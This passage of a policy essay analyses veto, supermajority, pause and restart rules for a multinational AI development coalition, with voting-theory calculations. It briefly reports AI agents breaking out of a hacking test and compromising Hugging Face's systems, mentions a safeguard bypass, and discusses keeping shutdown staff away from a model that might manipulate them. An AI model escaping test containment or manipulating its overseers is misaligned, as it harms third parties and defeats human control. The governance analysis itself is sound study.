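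When a member of the Security Council vetoes an action, other countries can often take it anyway, alone or as a group. Similarly, a veto in a joint AI project stops the shared laboratory, but it doesn't stop a company or country outside the project from doing the same work. The calculations above don't account for this because they assume that a veto blocks the work completely.

The philosopher William MacAskill called this problem the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), and credited the name to Nick Beckstead. MacAskill was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, when its donors had far more money than before. He described a situation in which everyone can veto what others do, so the most pessimistic person decides. In the cases he had in mind, the vetoes were informal. People planning a project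 ask for advice, one adviser objects strongly, and the planners then feel it would be irresponsible to go on, even when they should. He had also seen people use the unilateralist's curse to argue that organisations shouldn't compete with each other at all.

MacAskill noticed that people get criticised for projects that go wrong, but hardly ever for projects they didn't start. If that holds for governments, a state that wrongly blocks a useful AI model will face little criticism, because nobody can identify the people the model would have helped. His evidence was his own impression of one community, which he thought was too cautious overall. Six months after he wrote this, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been expected to provide much of the community's new funding. The collapse had nothing to do with vetoes, but it is a reason to be wary of his view that the community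 was managing its risks well.

MacAskill's remedy was to follow the median, or middle, view, as a majority vote does.

### From the curse to a one-way veto

The 2016 paper's principle of conformity applies to blocking a project as much as to launching one, so the paper gives no special support to the power to stop. The majority vote it recommends would bind the losing side, whether that side wanted to proceed or to stop. If eight states want to deploy a model and a ninth vetoes it, the ninth is acting unilaterally.

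So anyone who wants to argue from the curse to a one-way veto has to add reasons for treating the two directions differently. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Without the veto, any member could launch alone.
2. A wrong launch does much more harm than a wrong delay.
3. The members can undo a halt, but they can't undo a launch.
4. The members' errors are largely independent of each other.

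Therefore any one member should be able to halt the project, and a launch should need broad agreement.

The first and fourth premises together produce the curse, since several people make separate mistakes and any one of them can act on theirs. The second and third explain why the coalition should accept the reverse curse to avoid the original one. All four are plausible when several companies or governments are each building their own models. But the proposal is for a coalition, which already has some rule for deciding when to launch.

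### Whether any member could launch alone

If the nine states share one laboratory and decide by majority, with one vote each, a state that badly overestimates a model's value can't get it deployed unless at least four others agree. So the first premise is false for this coalition. The table compares majority voting with the two extremes, again assuming that members' errors are independent and have a variance of 1.

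| Rule among nine members | Wrongly launches when V* = −1 | Wrongly holds back when V* = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member may launch | 78.9% | Under 0.001% |
| Five must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Any one member may block | Under 0.001% | 78.9% |

Replacing solo launch with a majority vote prevents over 99 per cent of the wrong launches and adds few wrong refusals. Giving every member a veto prevents the remaining 0.7 per cent, but it also blocks almost four in five of the good projects. A majority vote is less reliable on closer calls, getting projects worth −0.5 or +0.5 wrong about 11 per cent of the time, but a veto for every member would stop nearly all the good ones.

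A member might ignore a majority vote and launch without the others' permission, either from a laboratory of its own or, if it is the host, by taking the finished model and deploying it. In that case the first premise is true, but a veto doesn't help, since a state that ignores a vote of eight to one will also ignore a veto. A ban on separate projects would help, as would an arrangement that makes solo launch physically difficult, like Forethought's proposal that each founding member hold only part of the encrypted weights. The coalition can adopt either and still decide by majority.

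Unequal votes are a better reason for doubt. Forethought would give the United States 52 per cent of the vote, enough to launch a training run alone if that counted as an ordinary decision. The curse wouldn't apply in its usual form, because the United States would make the decision even when it wasn't the most optimistic member. But on the same assumptions, a single decision-maker wrongly goes ahead with a project worth −1 about twenty times as often as a majority of nine equal members. The coalition could deal with this without giving all nine a veto, by requiring more votes than any one state holds, as Forethought proposes for deployment and other major decisions.

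The curse can also return between projects. If the coalition is one of four groups that could each release a dangerous model, and all four want what is best for everyone, each has a reason to hold back unless its estimate of the release's value is well above zero. This supports more caution than a majority vote based on members' plain estimates would provide. The members can add that caution and still decide by majority if they agree to vote yes only when their estimates clear a higher bar. This works properly only if the other groups are similarly cautious.

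Even where the first premise holds, the alarming figures for large groups apply to people who never ask why nobody else has acted. In *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, actors who do ask launch wrongly far less often, though they still do worse than a majority vote.

Independent errors among members don't justify replacing a majority vote with a veto for every member. They make a majority vote accurate, and they also make it likely that at least one of nine members will wrongly object.

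In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out when a committee should require more than a majority. Requiring more votes always makes a committee accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones. They proved that a majority is best if members are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one and projects are worth nothing on average. A stricter rule is better if projects do more harm than good on average and members are at least as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one.

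With AI, the worry is mostly about damage, which is the second premise. The third matters because the 78.9 per cent in the table is calculated as if every block were final. If a halt lasts a month and the members then look again, the coalition may lose only that month to a mistaken halt. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* asked opponents of an action to argue from its specific harms, and an argument from these two premises does that. The curse is a good reason not to let any member launch alone. Whether each member should also be able to stop what most of the others want depends on how much worse a wrong launch is than a wrong delay, and on how easily the coalition can restart a halted project.

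## How many members should have to agree

Even honest, well-informed members will often disagree about whether to launch. If eight of nine states think a model is safe to deploy, it probably is, though the ninth state's objection makes that a little less likely. To choose a threshold, the coalition has to decide how much evidence a split vote provides and how much evidence it needs before risking a launch that could do far more harm than a delay.

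### What a split vote is worth

Suppose a launch is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone votes. Each of N members judges it honestly and independently, and is right with probability *q*. In the earlier tables, *q* was 84.1 per cent for projects worth +1 or −1.

If the launch is good, the chance that a particular set of *k* members votes yes and the rest vote no is *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(N − *k*). If it is bad, the members who voted yes are the ones who got it wrong, so the chance is (1 − *q*)^*k* × *q*^(N − *k*). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the launch is good:

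odds = (*q*/(1 − *q*))^(2*k* − N)

Each yes vote multiplies the odds that the launch is good by *q*/(1 − *q*), and each no vote divides them by the same amount. If members are right 80 per cent of the time, that factor is 4. In a vote of six to three, the three no votes cancel three of the yes votes, and the other three yes votes give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The launch is then 64 times as likely to be good as bad.

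Those odds are still too low if a bad launch would do a thousand times as much harm as a good one would do good. The expected loss from launching is the chance that the launch is bad times the loss from wrongly going ahead. The expected loss from holding back is the chance that the launch is good times the loss from wrongly holding back. The members should therefore launch when the odds that the launch is good exceed the loss ratio, which is the loss from wrongly going ahead divided by the loss from wrongly holding back.

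The table gives the best threshold for nine members at two levels of skill. The last two columns show how often projects pass when members are right 80 per cent of the time.

| Votes needed | Best for loss ratios of (*q* = 0.8) | Best for loss ratios of (*q* = 0.6) | Good projects that pass (*q* = 0.8) | Bad projects that pass (*q* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 to 4 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 98% | 2% |
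| 6 | 4 to 64 | 1.5 to 3.4 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 64 to 1,024 | 3.4 to 7.6 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 1,024 to 16,384 | 7.6 to 17 | 44% | 0.002% |
| 9 | 16,384 to 262,144 | 17 to 38 | 13% | 0.00005% |

If each of nine members judges correctly with probability *q* = 0.8, a unanimity rule approves about one bad project in two million but rejects 87 per cent of good ones. Unanimity is the best rule only if a wrong launch is at least 16,384 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If a wrong launch is 200 times as bad, requiring seven votes is best.

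With less able members, unanimity becomes the best rule at a much lower loss ratio. At *q* = 0.6, it is best from a ratio of about 17, because each vote is such weak evidence that the coalition needs all nine. Above 38, even nine votes are not enough to justify launching.

### Skill, size and prior odds

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out the general rule. They imagined a decision-maker who consults several experts and wants the highest average payoff. If the experts are equally able, a launch needs this share of the votes:

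½ × [1 + (ln L + ln R) / (N × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))]

Here L is the loss ratio, R is the odds against the launch before anyone votes, and ln is the natural logarithm. For nine members with *q* = 0.8, a loss ratio of 200 and even prior odds, the required share is 71 per cent, or 6.4 votes, so seven members have to agree.

The prior odds affect the number of votes needed exactly as the loss ratio does. If nine out of ten launches of this kind turn out badly, R is 9, which has the same effect as multiplying the loss ratio by nine, and the coalition needs eight votes instead of seven. If nine out of ten turn out well, it needs six. Nitzan and Paroush's *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) justifies supermajorities in this way, based on the strength of the initial case for the status quo and the members' ability and number.

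A launch should require fewer votes when members have better judgement. At a loss ratio of 200, a coalition whose members are right 70 per cent of the time should require eight votes, but only six if they are right 90 per cent of the time. Sah and Stiglitz proved that when both kinds of error are equally likely, the best rule moves towards a simple majority as members get better at judging. So a coalition that paid for better safety tests could require fewer votes to launch.

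The size of the coalition matters too, because the odds depend on the lead in votes rather than the share. With *q* = 0.8 and a loss ratio of 200, a launch needs a lead of at least four votes. Twenty members could then launch on a vote of twelve to eight, but five members would have to be unanimous. For any loss ratio from 4 to 64, unanimity is the best rule for three members, but nine members should need only six votes. Each state that joins a coalition therefore makes it harder to justify giving every member a veto.

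The same reasoning applies to someone who takes advice from several AI systems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers fourteen advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent when they split eight to six. A coalition that publishes only "approved" or "not approved" leaves out the vote split, which affects how likely the decision is to be right.

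Members may also be more prone to one error than to the other. Sah and Stiglitz give each error its own probability, and point out that if members hardly ever approve a bad project, one member's approval should be enough. Suppose each member approves 5 per cent of bad projects but only 60 per cent of good ones. A yes then multiplies the odds that the project is good by 12, while a no divides them by only about 2.4. At a loss ratio of 200, the coalition should launch with four votes in favour and five against. If officials get blamed for disasters but not for missed opportunities, as MacAskill suspected, they may well vote like this, and a unanimity rule would add more caution to votes that are already cautious.

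Unanimity can require fewer evaluations if members are asked one at a time. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. It approves the same projects as a unanimous committee but stops at the first refusal. With nine members and *q* = 0.8, it needs 1.25 evaluations on average to reject a bad project and 4.3 to deal with a good one. A committee always needs nine, but it can do them all at once, so it decides faster, and Sah and Stiglitz find that the hierarchy loses most from delay. Koh's *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and The Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (2003) derives the best way to consult people in turn when each decision has a cost, and finds that the case for requiring everyone's approval, or only one person's, is fragile.

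Voting is pointless when even a unanimous vote could not change the decision. Nitzan and Paroush showed that this happens when the stakes and the prior odds outweigh all the experts put together, and that the decision-maker should then decide without consulting them. At a loss ratio of a million, nine members with *q* = 0.8 could not change the decision even if they all agreed. The coalition could add a tenth member and require all ten to agree, or improve its tests until each member is right 90 per cent of the time, in which case eight votes out of nine would be enough.

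### Pausing instead of cancelling

So far we have assumed that every refusal is final. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to wait and learn more before deciding, which is large when someone can postpone an action but can't undo it.

Suppose a good launch brings a benefit of 1, a bad launch loses 200, and a one-month pause loses 0.01. Assume for now that the members learn during the month whether the launch is good. The expected loss from launching at once is 200 times the chance that the launch is bad, and a pause replaces it with a loss of 0.01. When all nine members with *q* = 0.8 are in favour, the expected loss from launching is 0.0008, so they should launch. With one objector it is 0.012, slightly more than 0.01, so they should wait.

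One objector is therefore enough to justify a pause. If the members could only launch or cancel for good, they would need three objectors to justify cancelling. The launch is 1,024 times as likely to be good as bad with two objectors but only 64 times as likely with three, which is below the loss ratio of 200. If a pause were available, it would still be better than cancelling with three objectors, because the launch is much more likely to be good than bad and a month's delay does little harm. The members should cancel without a pause only if at least seven of them object.

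Dividing the loss by the cost of the pause shows this quickly. It raises the loss ratio from 200 to 20,000, which is in the range where all nine members should agree before launching without a pause.

The next table shows the average payoff per project when half of all projects are good. Someone who always knew which projects were good would average 0.5.

| Votes needed to launch at once | If other projects are cancelled | If other projects wait a month |
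|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.47 | −1.46 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.490 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.491 |

If a refusal cancels the project, giving each of the nine members a veto achieves only a fifth of what requiring seven to agree would. The veto is the best rule in the table if a refusal only delays the project by a month. Members would pause 87 per cent of good projects, but each of those would lose only one per cent of its value.

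If members' errors are independent, requiring two objectors instead of one to pause a project makes almost no difference, with a loss of about 0.0003 per project. A coalition that fears one member will abuse the right to pause could therefore require a second objector.

The case for letting a single member pause is also fragile. One objection would not justify a month's pause if the month had less than an 82 per cent chance of settling the question and the members would otherwise launch as planned. With two objectors, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. An eight-month pause, roughly as long as the microbiologists' pause on recombinant DNA, would mean a loss of 0.08 at the same monthly rate, which two objections would justify but one would not. The loss would be greater if a rival could use the time to launch first.

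### Nine readers of one report

All these figures assume that members make their mistakes separately, and nine governments judging the same model may not. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain that independence would require that nothing except the truth influence all the votes at once. In courtrooms and many expert panels, they argue, voters instead infer the truth from a shared body of evidence. Jurors who see the same misleading evidence will tend to be misled together, however many of them there are.

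For an AI coalition, that evidence might be a single safety evaluation. Suppose the evaluation is right 95 per cent of the time and each of the nine members reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time. A unanimous yes then makes it almost certain that the evaluation was favourable. But the launch can't be more likely to be good than the evaluation is to be right, so the odds that it is good never rise above 19 to 1. A vote of seven to two gives odds of 18.7 to 1, and a unanimous vote gives 19.0 to 1. At a loss ratio of 200, no vote would justify a launch. At a loss ratio of 10, six votes would be enough, and requiring all nine would only add refusals.

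A second evaluation would help far more than a stricter rule. If another team tested the model independently, with the same accuracy, and also found it safe, the odds that it is safe could reach 361 to 1. An objection from a state that ran its own test should also carry more weight than one from a state that read the common report differently than the others did.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) splits each member's error into an individual part and a shared part. The threshold affects only the individual part, so it matters less as members' errors become more alike, and not at all once they are identical. This applies directly to a coalition that uses AI systems to check other AI systems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* cites a study in which nine AI judges made such similar mistakes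 that their votes were worth only two independent ones. Two independent votes at *q* = 0.8 can raise the odds to at most 16.

Shared errors can also make a unanimous yes a bad sign. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* shows that if members' mistakes overlap more on bad projects than on good ones, or the reverse, additional yes votes need not strengthen the case for a project.

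A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence that a project is good than a vote with one dissent. Suppose nine members vote independently on good projects, but one in a hundred bad projects has a hidden flaw that no test in use can find, so all nine approve it. After a unanimous yes, the odds that the project is good are only about 13 to 1, because nearly all the bad projects that get nine votes have the hidden flaw. After a vote of eight to one, the odds are over 16,000 to 1, because the dissent rules out that flaw. The effect would be weaker in practice, since a real flaw would probably fool some members and not others. Members should still find out whether a unanimous vote came from separate judgements or from everyone relying on the same test.

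### Members who judge better than others

The states in a coalition are unlikely to be equally good at judging a model, because the host has the staff, the data centres and the longest experience of the system. Nitzan and Paroush show that when members differ in accuracy, the best rule gives each a weight of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the member's chance of being right, and compares the total weights for and against. A member who is right 95 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.94, nearly five times the 0.62 of a member who is right 65 per cent of the time.

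Suppose the host judges correctly 95 per cent of the time and the other eight members 65 per cent of the time. At a loss ratio of 200 with even prior odds, the coalition should launch if the host and at least six of the others are in favour. If the host objects, the coalition should not launch even if all eight others are in favour. So unequal skill can justify a veto, but only for a member whose judgement is much better than the others'.

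This is awkward, because the host also has the most opportunity to take the model for itself. The weights assume that members report their judgement honestly. A host that wanted to launch for its own benefit would vote yes whatever it knew, so the others could learn nothing from its vote. They would do better to improve their own judgement by putting inspectors in the laboratory and running their own tests. Raising the other eight members to 80 per cent accuracy would let the coalition launch over the host's objection if all eight agreed.

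Governments may also refuse to rank one another by competence, which would prevent them from using the best rule, weighted voting. For committees with equal votes, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) prove in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that the best threshold is the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in a mixture of the two. The result holds when each member simply believes that one option is better, but it can fail if members hold their views with different degrees of confidence, as governments surely do.

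Giving members equal votes still wastes some of their knowledge. If a committee has one member who is always right and two who are right two-thirds of the time, a majority vote is right eight times in nine. The committee would always be right if one of the weaker members always voted yes and the other always voted no, because the third member would then decide every question. Members who consider when their vote would change the result may also vote against their own opinion, and *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) gives this as the reason unanimity can work badly.

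### Weitzman's rule for cooling the planet

Members may also disagree because they want different things. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, studied this using the example of cooling the planet with particles in the air. Each country prefers a particular amount of cooling, and if there is no rule, the country that wants the most sets the level. Weitzman calls that country the free driver, in contrast to the free rider, who leaves others to pay.

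His proposed rule sets one threshold for raising the level of cooling and another for lowering it. Each person loses λ for each unit of cooling above the amount they prefer and 1 − λ for each unit below it. A small increase hurts everyone who already has enough and helps everyone who wants more. If a share *s* of people want more, the total gain per unit is *s*(1 − λ) and the total loss is (1 − *s*)λ, so the increase is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than λ. Raising the level should therefore take a share λ of the votes, and lowering it only 1 − λ.

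Weitzman suggested "somewhat arbitrarily" that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. That makes λ three-quarters, so raising the level of cooling would take three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take one-quarter. He thought a more cautious person might choose four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. He proposed weighting votes by population and conceded that the scheme was almost certainly naive, since states have rarely let international votes bind them.

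Among nine equal states, Weitzman's three-quarters rule would require seven votes to raise the level and three to lower it. One state could lower it alone if λ were 8/9, which corresponds to a loss ratio of 8. Nine honest judges with *q* = 0.8 should not require unanimity until the loss ratio reaches 16,384. The thresholds differ because each objector in Weitzman's model really would be worse off, so its loss counts in full, whereas a lone objector is probably mistaken when members want the same thing and differ only in judgement.

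An AI coalition will have both kinds of disagreement. A state might oppose a model because its tests look worrying, or because the model would put many of its citizens out of work. Weitzman's rule is better suited to the second objection and to decisions about amounts, such as a limit on the computing power used for training. It is harder to apply to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model's weights. It also assumes that everyone loses at the same rate for each unit above or below what they want, which Weitzman said he could not firmly justify.

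Under his rule, the same split of votes can never pass two opposing motions, which would be useful for any coalition that sets separate thresholds for launching and halting. If seven of nine states want more cooling, at most two can want less, and two are too few to reverse the increase. But if a coalition of nine required six votes to launch and one to halt, a split of six to three would pass both motions. To prevent this, the two thresholds must add up to at least one more than the number of members. If launching takes six votes, halting must take at least four, and one member can have the power to halt only if launching takes all nine.

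### Losses that no one can price

Every threshold in the first table depends on a loss ratio, and there is no agreed ratio for the most capable AI systems. Bostrom and colleagues noted that in practice the value of an action is seldom a number that people can easily compare. With AI, one member may fear a few months of fraud, while another fears that humanity will permanently lose control of the system.

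A rough estimate of the loss ratio is often enough, because the threshold changes slowly. When members are right 80 per cent of the time, the ratio must rise sixteenfold to add one vote to the threshold. A state that puts the ratio at 100 and another that puts it at 1,000 should both accept a threshold of seven votes out of nine. They only have to argue about the ratio if their estimates are further apart, such as 100 and a million.

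Rare catastrophes can push estimates that far apart, because the loss ratio is an average over all the ways a launch could go wrong. Suppose most bad launches lose ten times what a good launch gains, but one in a thousand loses a million times that gain. The average is about 1,010, just low enough for seven votes. If one bad launch in 500 loses that much, the average is about 2,010 and the coalition needs eight. If one in two does, even nine votes are not enough. No one has the data to choose between one in 500 and one in a thousand, or even to rule out one in two.

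Some people treat human extinction as an infinite loss because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. That view doesn't by itself determine how many members should have to agree to a launch. It would forbid any launch that had any chance of causing extinction, however many members voted for it, but it would also forbid the coalition to hold back if that carried any chance of extinction.

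Members who can't estimate the loss can work backwards from the rule they prefer. Anyone who wants a permanent veto for each of nine members with *q* = 0.8 must believe that one wrong launch would be worse than 16,000 wrong refusals. Some people believe this about a system that might escape human control, but fewer would say it about a new version of a model the public already uses. This is a reason to set different thresholds for different launches.

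Estimates of *q* are no more reliable. No coalition has a record of judging such launches, and members who think they are right 80 per cent of the time may really be right 60 per cent of the time. At a loss ratio of 30, a group whose members are right 80 per cent of the time needs six votes to launch, while one whose members are right 60 per cent of the time needs nine. Members can partly measure their skill, though not the loss, by each judging models with known flaws and counting the mistakes.

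Weitzman thought that the parties should ideally settle the relative weight of the two errors at a constitutional convention, well before anyone was ready to start cooling the planet. Delegates would not yet know which side of a later dispute their country would be on. If an AI coalition waits until it has a finished model, each state will already know whether it wants to launch and can choose the loss ratio that gives the answer it prefers.

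## What counts as halting: defaults, duration and restart

How much power a right to halt gives a member depends on what happens when the members do nothing, both before and after the halt. The right gives little power if work can resume the next day, and far more if work can't resume until everyone agrees.

### Stopping, renewing and restarting

Suppose eight of the nine states training a model want to continue and one wants to stop. Under a stop rule, the run continues unless a member halts it. Under a renewal rule, the run lapses at the end of each month unless all nine members renew it. The run ends under both rules, because any single member can call a halt or withhold its renewal.

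The rules differ when a state stays silent. A state may do so because its government has fallen, an official has missed a deadline, or it prefers not to commit itself. If each state fails to reply one month in twenty, for unrelated reasons, there is a 37 per cent chance that a renewal rule will end a run that nobody opposes. A stop rule avoids this, but if only one state has noticed a danger, there is a one-in-twenty chance that it won't act and the run will go on.

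People sometimes fail to press stop buttons. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. They needed no permission to press it and no expertise to recognise the danger. An official with an ambiguous test result will find it even easier to leave the decision to the other eight governments. This is a reason to require renewal at the few points where the danger rises sharply, such as the move from testing to internal use, and to rely on a stop rule between them.

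Neither rule settles what happens after the run has stopped. That depends on a restart rule, which could require anything from one vote to nine. Political scientists call the default that applies when members fail to agree the "reversion rule". Fritz Scharpf argued in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988) that the effect of unanimity depends crucially on this default. When European governments first negotiated a common farm policy, each would have been free to set its own policy if they had failed to agree. Once the common policy existed, it continued unless they all agreed to change it, even if only one government still wanted it.

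Hovi and Sprinz argue in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006) that, under unanimity, the least enthusiastic state decides whether to adopt a measure and the most enthusiastic decides whether to abolish it. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could, in principle, have blocked economic sanctions on Iraq. After the Council imposed them, any permanent member could keep them in place.

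A one-way veto with a unanimous restart goes further than the sanctions did, because one state can impose the halt as well as prolong it. The most worried state then decides both when the run stops and when it resumes. If a simple majority can restart the run, that state can keep it halted on its own only until the members next meet.

Founders will find little guidance in existing law. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop, and none fully specifies when operation may resume.

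### How long a good project waits

Nine members who are each right 80 per cent of the time will unanimously approve only 13.4 per cent of good projects. Suppose one member has halted a good project, all nine review it every month, and it restarts only when nobody objects. It will need about seven and a half reviews on average (1/0.134), and there is an 18 per cent chance it will still be halted after a year.

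This assumes that members judge the project afresh each month and make new, independent mistakes. But a member who objects once may well object again for the same reason, so a mistaken halt could last indefinitely.

The founders could limit the damage by making halts expire after 30 days, letting two-thirds of the members override them, or giving each member only one halt. The table assumes that one member has already called a halt, that reviews are monthly, and that there is no separate vote to cancel the project.

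| How a halt ends | Average wait for a good project | Chance that a bad project resumes within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All nine approve a restart | 7.5 months | Under 0.001% |
| It expires after 30 days, but any member may call another | 7.5 months | Under 0.001% |
| It expires after 30 days, and nobody may call another | 1 month | 100% |
| Six of the nine override it at a monthly review | 1.1 months | 4% |
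| It expires after 30 days, and each member has only one | 2.8 months | 100% |

An expiry date does not limit how long a project stays halted if any member may call a new halt as soon as the old one ends. If halts last a month, the project can resume only if no member objects, which is in effect a unanimous review every month.

If each member can halt a project only once, and every member that objects in a given month uses its halt right away, a bad project is delayed only about two months. This is less than the delay for a good project, because most members object to the bad one immediately and use up their halts together. They could extend the delay to nine months by taking turns, but they would have to coordinate. A single halt per member therefore gives the group time to vote on cancelling the project, but can't replace that vote.

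The override works best here. After a lone objector halts the project, the members have a month to test the model again, and the objector can try to persuade three others. If the objector succeeds, the project stays stopped, because only five members remain to vote for a restart, one short of the six needed. The override also removes the conflict between launching on six votes and halting on one. If the members split six to three, the six prevail after a month's delay.

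Frequent reviews also give bad projects more chances to pass. A majority of these nine members would approve a bad project only 2 per cent of the time at any one review, but the chance that it passes at least once in a year of monthly reviews is 21 per cent.

Adding up the votes from successive reviews would solve this if members made a fresh judgement each time instead of repeating their last vote, so each review should rest on new tests. At a loss ratio of 200, a launch needs a lead of four votes. If the coalition restarted a project once its total lead over all reviews reached four, about three-quarters of good projects would restart at the first review and nearly all by the second. At most 0.4 per cent of bad projects would restart, however many reviews they had.

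### The terms of a halt right

The founders also have to settle what may trigger a halt. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would use the amount of computation in a training run. It is easy to measure, and a limit on it takes effect before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures that nobody thought to look for. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given ability, so a panel of experts would have to revise the limit regularly. If a fixed limit were the only trigger, the coalition would lose the main advantage of a one-way veto, which is that a state can act on something the others have missed. A coalition could combine automatic halts at agreed limits with a right for each member to call a halt on its own judgement.

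Members also need to agree on what a halt covers. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agreement to pause has to list the activities it prohibits or, more cautiously, the ones it permits. Safety testing should be permitted, or the members will have no new evidence at the next review.

A halt can easily reach further than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A halt can also reach too little, since an AI system stopped in one place may keep running elsewhere. And it can single out one state. Aarne and Petrie worry that a bloc with enough votes could write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by a single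 country. In a shared project with data centres in several countries, a halt should therefore apply to all of them alike.

Someone has to carry out an order to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the data centres off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote switch. Instead, a staff member in a rotating post would carry out every such order. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. In a nine-state project, each data centre would need someone in this post, who would have to obey pause orders from nine governments.

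Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for a project run by the US government would require more senior approval the longer a halt lasted. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once but would have to send a justification to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, it would go to the project's board and a senior official a few hours later. A coalition of states could follow the same pattern by letting one state halt a run for 30 days, two for 90, and four indefinitely.

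Overrides are harder to design when votes are unequal. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes, and would require major decisions to win two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If overriding a halt were a major decision, the other eight founders could never override an American halt, because they would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes. The United States could override anyone else's halt with the support of five other founders who together held at least 15 per cent.

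A restart also needs a test of whether the danger has passed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined set criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. He compares several ways to end a limit on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to the danger, and developers could use the time to prepare to speed up when it arrives. A council of experts could judge the danger directly, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent being overruled. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. For a single training run, Hastings-Woodhouse's test is more practical. The technical teams would have to present evidence that resuming is safe, and the board might need a supermajority to approve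 it.

Requiring a member to give reasons makes a restart easier, because the others know what to fix. In the Anthropic case, the government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards, though it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do the same things. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, less than three weeks after the order.

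Some reasons for a halt will rest on secret intelligence that a state won't show to eight others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, refers staff members' technical objections to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. A coalition could let a similar panel hear the secret evidence and report only whether that evidence supports the halt. The panel could also send inspectors or review the laboratory's logs. But these checks should come after the halt has begun, because a state that had to prove its case first could only request a halt.

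### A system that people rely on

Suppose the coalition deployed its model two years ago, and hospitals now use it to monitor patients and power companies use it to defend their networks. Switching it off overnight could kill people, so stopping is no longer the cautious choice. A state that shuts it down alone takes a risky action on everyone's behalf, which is the problem the unilateralist's curse describes.

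Perez points out that even an escalator can injure its riders if someone stops it without cause, and an industrial process plant has to shut down in sequence. The American order of June 2026 also did harm by stopping something. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and they too lost access to it.

On the earlier figures, one objector out of nine was enough to justify a pause that lost a hundredth of a good launch's value. Switching off the system would take two objectors to justify if it lost a tenth of the system's value, and three if it lost all of it.

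The coalition could let any one state freeze such a system, so that it gets no new users, updates or permissions, but require several states to agree before switching it off. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring high-risk systems to a halt "in a safe state", though Perez notes that laws rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

A better answer is to make switching off less dangerous before anyone depends on the system. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the safety case to include an emergency plan before a model goes into internal use. Founders could likewise refuse to deploy a model until its users have a working fallback, such as an older model or staff who can do the job without AI. One state could then stop the new model with little disruption, provided the users keep practising with the fallback.

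### Weights and cyber operations

Nobody can recall published weights, so a right to halt their release works only if the rules require a delay, say 30 days, between the vote and the release, when any member can stop it. A mistaken halt does little harm, because the members can still release the weights later.

Technical protections can change the voting rule by accident. Finke mentions proposals in which states hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A state that holds an indispensable key has a permanent veto, even if the treaty lets vetoes expire or be overridden. To match a two-thirds rule, the founders would have to use known cryptographic methods to split the key into nine parts, any six of which would be enough.

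If a coalition's members can't agree on a cyber operation against a rival, no attack takes place, so requiring broad agreement preserves a safe default, at least while the rival is not attacking them. Stopping an operation halfway is harder. The coalition can withdraw its own agents (AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions), but it may not be able to remove code they left on the rival's machines, and it can't call off the rival's retaliation by voting to halt.

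The coalition may not know what it needs to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez says that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

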